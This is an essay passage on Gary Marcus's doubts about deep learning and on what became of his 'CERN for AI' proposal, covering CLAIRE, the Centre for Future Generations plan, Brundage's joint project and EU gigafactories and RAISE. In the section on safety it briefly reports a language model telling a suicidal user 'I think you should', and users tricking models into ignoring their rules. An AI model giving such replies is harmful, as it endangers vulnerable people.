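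Like Marcus, LeCun doubted language models. In 2022 he called existing deep learning "necessary but not sufficient", and he and Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Marcus complained that LeCun was repeating his arguments without crediting him. Their arguments were similar, although LeCun wanted the missing parts to be mostly learned.

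Marcus also still believed in the lesson of his even-number experiment, and he applied it to large language models in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann. He also said there that generative AI doesn't work for the kind of formal reasoning needed in chess. The proofs of 2026 are the best evidence against this. The training data could not have contained proofs of open problems, and formal proof is about as strict as reasoning gets. Each step may resemble something in the data, with only the combination being new, but the same is true of most proofs by people.

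### Deep learning continued, or a hybrid?

Marcus can also argue that the systems that succeeded were not purely deep learning. He had asked for neural networks combined with symbolic methods, and in the interview with Hoffmann he counted AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning program for predicting protein shapes, as such a system. But AlphaFold relies heavily on attention, the transformer's central operation, and learned from known protein structures, so a supporter of deep learning could claim it just as easily.

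Reasoning training is best classed as deep learning. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. The network is still a transformer trained by back-propagation. The steps are written in words or formulas, which are symbols of a sort, but no programmer supplies rules for getting from one to the next.

Tools are different, because a model that writes and runs a program is manipulating symbols in exactly Marcus's sense. A model that can write and run a one-line copying program no longer has the problem he found in his even-number experiment, even if it would struggle on its own with numbers it hasn't seen. Lean is also symbolic, and it lets a mathematician trust a machine's proof without following every step. METR's time horizons also describe models working with tools, so they are partly due to ordinary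 software.

This supports Marcus's claim that symbols would remain useful, but isn't quite the design he had in mind. He wanted explicit variables and structured knowledge inside the system's own reasoning. The laboratories mostly gave a trained network the same general-purpose software that people use, and the network learned when to use it. The network still has to determine which calculation to run. Testing the same model on the same problems with and without the tools would show how much they contribute, and the answer would probably vary a good deal between arithmetic, programming and proof.

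The tools also leave his proposal about innateness largely untested. He wanted machines to start with notions of space, time and objects, and many of the visual errors in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* involve these. Building in those notions might help, but so might more training on pictures and video, as LeCun would expect.

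## What became of the proposal for a CERN for AI?

By December 2026 nobody had built the laboratory that Marcus proposed. Researchers, think tanks and the European Commission had adopted the phrase "CERN for AI", mostly for projects with other aims.

### Why CERN?

CERN dates from 1954, when a convention between twelve European states came into force. Its 25 current member states fund it and sit on the council that makes its important decisions, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Their contributions for 2026 come to about 1.23 billion Swiss francs, a fifth of it from Germany, CERN reports. Much of the budget goes on machines such as the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of particles collide. Over 600 institutes and universities use the facilities. CERN covers only part of the cost of their experiments, and funding agencies in the participating countries pay the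 rest. This combination of a central machine and a scattered research community matters for some of the later arguments.

Besides criticising companies and university groups, Marcus argued in 2017 that intelligence had too many parts for any one laboratory. According to ITU, he told the Geneva summit that psychologists, neural-network researchers, specialists in classical AI and experts in security and program verification would have to work together. CERN appealed to him because thousands of researchers there built things that no single laboratory could, and worked on problems that industry might neglect. In an interview that year with Alice Lloyd George for the podcast The Flux, he also said that companies weren't focused on what society needed from AI.

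A laboratory of this kind needs a problem for everyone to work on. A fellow participant in Geneva had asked for one, and Marcus didn't have an answer. He wished for something like Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, to direct AI researchers to the humanitarian problems where they could help most. By his later accounts, though, the 2017 proposal was about medicine. In a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said he had suggested "language understanding for medicine" as the rallying cry. Far more medical papers appear than anyone can read. He wanted a system that could read a report of an experiment, work out whether it had a control group and combine its findings with those of other studies.

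Marcus thought this would require systems that combined neural networks and symbols, and a large store of knowledge that nobody wanted to build alone. The laboratory was therefore partly a way to fund the research approach he favoured. He said that others had taken up his suggestion but left out the shared mission, which he considered essential.

### A network instead of a laboratory

The first large European version came in 2018, when the AI researchers Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek proposed a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) in *A European Vision for AI*. They called it a distributed "CERN for AI". It would link existing laboratories, name some of them centres of excellence and add a central hub with computers, robotics laboratories and test facilities. The hub would have support staff but no permanent researchers. Scientists would visit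 for limited periods to work together, as computer scientists already did at Dagstuhl, a meeting centre in Germany.

CLAIRE's founders shared part of Marcus's scientific aim. They wanted to cover "all of AI", including knowledge representation, reasoning and planning as well as machine learning, and they expected future applications to combine these techniques more and more. Unlike Marcus, they didn't think the field was stuck. They credited machine learning with rapid progress and worried mainly that Europe was losing talent and falling behind the United States and China.

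They also had no single mission like reading medical papers. CLAIRE was much looser than what Marcus had in mind. It would support work on transport, farming, health care, industry and other fields, and would give a substantial part of its money to researchers with strong track records, without asking for long proposals. The community would agree on fundamental questions and update them regularly, while each researcher kept full academic freedom.

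CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* describes the idea as a signature element of the network's vision since 2018, but it also lists Marcus's op-ed among earlier uses.

### From medicine to safety

Marcus returned to the proposal in October 2023, in an essay called *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*. His focus in 2017 had been medicine, but he now supported a CERN for AI safety. He thought it was "still true" that some problems were too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough for the big companies. Every large technology company was doing some safety work, but he didn't think it added up to much. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to the facts, or that users couldn't trick it into ignoring its rules.

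Marcus blamed both problems on the same cause, so a laboratory for safe AI would have worked on much the same hybrid systems as a laboratory for medical reading. In 2021 he had argued that a language model couldn't reliably avoid harmful answers, because it had no explicit representation of what a person or a harm was. When a model told a suicidal user "I think you should," he blamed its architecture and considered filtering its output only a stopgap.

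In 2017 Marcus wanted the laboratory to get a stalled field moving, but by 2023 he wanted it because companies were putting unreliable systems into wide use. The two views are consistent, since a technology can be far from general intelligence and still be dangerous. He also wanted an international agency to work on rules, which CERN does not do for physics, as well as research. He and Anka Reuel had proposed such an agency in April 2023.

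### Two detailed designs

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, produced the most complete plan. *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, proposed an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The institution's programmes would cover basic research, large models, applications and hardware, and it would devote at least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff to basic research.

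The centre modelled the organisation less on CERN than on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA hires programme directors, gives them a hard problem and a deadline, and lets them fund whoever can help. At the new institution, some directors would coordinate universities and companies across Europe, while others would lead in-house teams on work that was sensitive or needed people to stay together for years.

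The first members would be countries in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, plus trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology. A board of member states would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the mission and one on scaling and deployment. The centre recommended making the institution a "joint undertaking", a legal form that the EU treaties allow (in Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) and that the EU already uses for its shared supercomputers.

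The centre estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The average annual cost would be roughly eight times what CERN's members pay each year.

Like Marcus's proposal, this plan does call for new methods. Its examples of basic research include networks with mathematical guarantees on their outputs and new architectures for more reliable reasoning. But Marcus had asked for a global effort whose results belonged to everyone. The centre was also meant to make Europe richer and more secure, and its most sensitive programmes would allow very little outside collaboration.

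Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, went further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, where he sketched a single civilian project that would pool the leading AI efforts of many companies and countries. They would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then scale AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute the benefits around the world. Brundage shared Marcus's view of AI as a common good, but his project would extend the leading companies' methods, whereas Marcus wanted a laboratory because he doubted those methods.

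### What the European Union is building

Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while she was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. The Commission has since used the label for two different projects.

The larger is a plan for "gigafactories", huge computing centres for training AI models. Von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for them in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative* quotes her speech, in which she called the partnership with industry "akin to a CERN for AI" because it would let all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models.

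The Commission opened bidding for seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026 and wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The total is about €30 billion, but accounts of the public share differ. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) gave the EU's planned investment as €10 billion, while Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, wrote that only about €1 billion was committed. Both may be right, since a planned investment isn't yet a commitment. In late November the whole initiative could still only "mobilise" the money, as Euronews' *L’UE lance l’initiative AI Gigafactories* (2026) put it.

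The gigafactories resemble CERN in that public money helps pay for machines no university could afford. They share little else with Marcus's proposal, because they are infrastructure rather than a research programme and are meant for very large models, the approach he wanted to get beyond.

The other project is the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE, which the European Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025. *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) describes it as a "virtual institute". The Commission intends RAISE to fulfil von der Leyen's promise, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE will link existing facilities across Europe, so that a biologist in Copenhagen or a climate scientist in Warsaw can use large-scale AI. Its core is €107 million in grants, less than 0.4% of what the Centre for Future Generations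 had asked for.

RAISE is mainly about using AI in science, whereas Marcus wanted a new science of AI. CORDIS's *Apply AI* describes one part that comes closer to his aim, a "Science for AI" pilot for a consortium of leading AI research institutions. But RAISE has no focus comparable to medical reading in Marcus's plan. *The RAISE trilemma*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes a similar criticism, warning that without focus the project might become "everything and nothing at once". The think tank wanted an independent institution with both a central hub and a network.

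### Objections to a central laboratory

Lipton had welcomed the spread of AI research to more places, and the history since 2017 gives some support to that preference. A small team, mostly at Google, developed the transformer while working on translation. No international council had to choose it in advance, and a council advised by Marcus might well have funded other work.

Marcus replied that having many laboratories doesn't guarantee many ideas. In 2021 he told the old joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He called the transformer the most powerful streetlight anyone had ever made, but doubted that the keys were there. The solution turned out to be closer to the transformer than he thought. His general point still holds, because competing companies can all choose the same method, though a single laboratory can limit itself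 to one method even more easily. The Centre for Future Generations tried to avoid this by planning many risky programmes at once, reasoning that the institution could be worthwhile even if only about 10% of them met their goals. The plan would work only if member governments tolerated the failure of the rest.

Another objection is that AI has nothing like a particle collider. Physicists share a collider because it is useless unless complete, and Hoos and colleagues accepted that AI depended less on a single facility. This was true in 2017, when the largest model in the transformer paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips, but it is less true now. The Centre for Future Generations noted that an EU "AI factory", the gigafactories' smaller predecessor, could spend at most €400 million on computing. That would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, while private companies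 were building clusters of over 100,000.

A computing cluster is still much easier to share than a collider, because many groups can use it at once, from anywhere, for unrelated work. The rising cost of computing is therefore a good argument for public computing centres but a weaker one for putting researchers in a single institution.

AI researchers also lacked an agreed target. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that theory had predicted, but Marcus and LeCun couldn't agree on whether any of Marcus's ten kinds of innate machinery were needed. A joint laboratory would have had to choose between their approaches or split the money. It could have avoided this more easily by agreeing on a problem than by agreeing on a theory. Each man could have tried to build a system that read medical papers, and the results would have shown whose worked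 better.

Incentives are a harder obstacle. A new particle has no obvious commercial or military use, so governments lose little by sharing it, whereas advanced AI is valuable for both. Brundage suggested that countries might join to cut the cost of competing, to gain access to AI they couldn't build or to influence the rules. Companies might prefer a joint project to strict regulation or nationalisation. These reasons are more convincing for countries and companies that are behind than for the leaders, who would be giving up an advantage. Brundage acknowledged that some countries, including the United States and China, had little or no trust in each other. The Centre for Future Generations makes the problem easier by limiting membership to Europe and its partners, but this would add another competitor to the race.

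Brundage also took seriously the risk that the project would become a slow bureaucracy or put too much power in a few hands. He thought it should leave work such as making chips to private companies when they did it better, and that its founders should plan in advance how to wind it down. To avoid concentrating power, he proposed separating where the AI is from who controls it. Many countries would have a say over the most important decisions, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. CERN is a precedent for shared control of a central facility, but its council has never controlled anything that one member could use to dominate the others.

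Brundage thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of a plan detailed enough to answer such worries, particularly those about the interests of companies and states. His own sketch left open how the project would commercialise its inventions, because he "ran out of steam" after some 10,000 words. The Centre for Future Generations has filled many of the gaps for a European institution, with a budget, a legal form and rules for membership. This wasn't enough to persuade the Commission, which chose computing centres and a small grant programme instead.

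### Does private progress weaken the case?

Marcus's most prominent reason for the proposal in 2017 was his doubt that companies and small university groups could get AI to its next stage. That reason no longer holds, because companies then did much of the work that got it there. The case for the mission he chose is also weaker. Commercial language models can now read a paper and report whether it had a control group, although doctors would need them to do so very reliably. Marcus had assumed that no company would put enough money into this directly, but none needed to, because the ability came with general models that companies built for other reasons.

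Private progress also made a public laboratory much more expensive. An organisation with CERN's income would have played a major part in AI research in 2017. The Centre for Future Generations reported that by January 2025 Microsoft alone was planning to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in one year. The centre cited the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, to argue that money was no longer decisive, but it still asked for more than €30 billion.

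In 2021 Marcus asked whether people wanted Google to work out general intelligence and keep the answer to itself. His argument about ownership has grown stronger as AI systems have become more capable. A laboratory is one possible response, but governments could also regulate the companies, tax them or pay for public access to their models, none of which would require thousands of researchers to move to one place.

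The safety argument for a public laboratory depends on what kind it is. One that studied why models fail and published its findings could be useful even if the companies stayed ahead, provided they gave it access to their systems. Brundage wanted a project with a large enough lead that it could slow down when safety required it. According to Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hoped for something similar, a decade or two of careful joint work in the manner of CERN. A public laboratory working alongside the companies can't serve that purpose. The companies would have to join it, and the more successful they become on their own, the less reason they have to do so.
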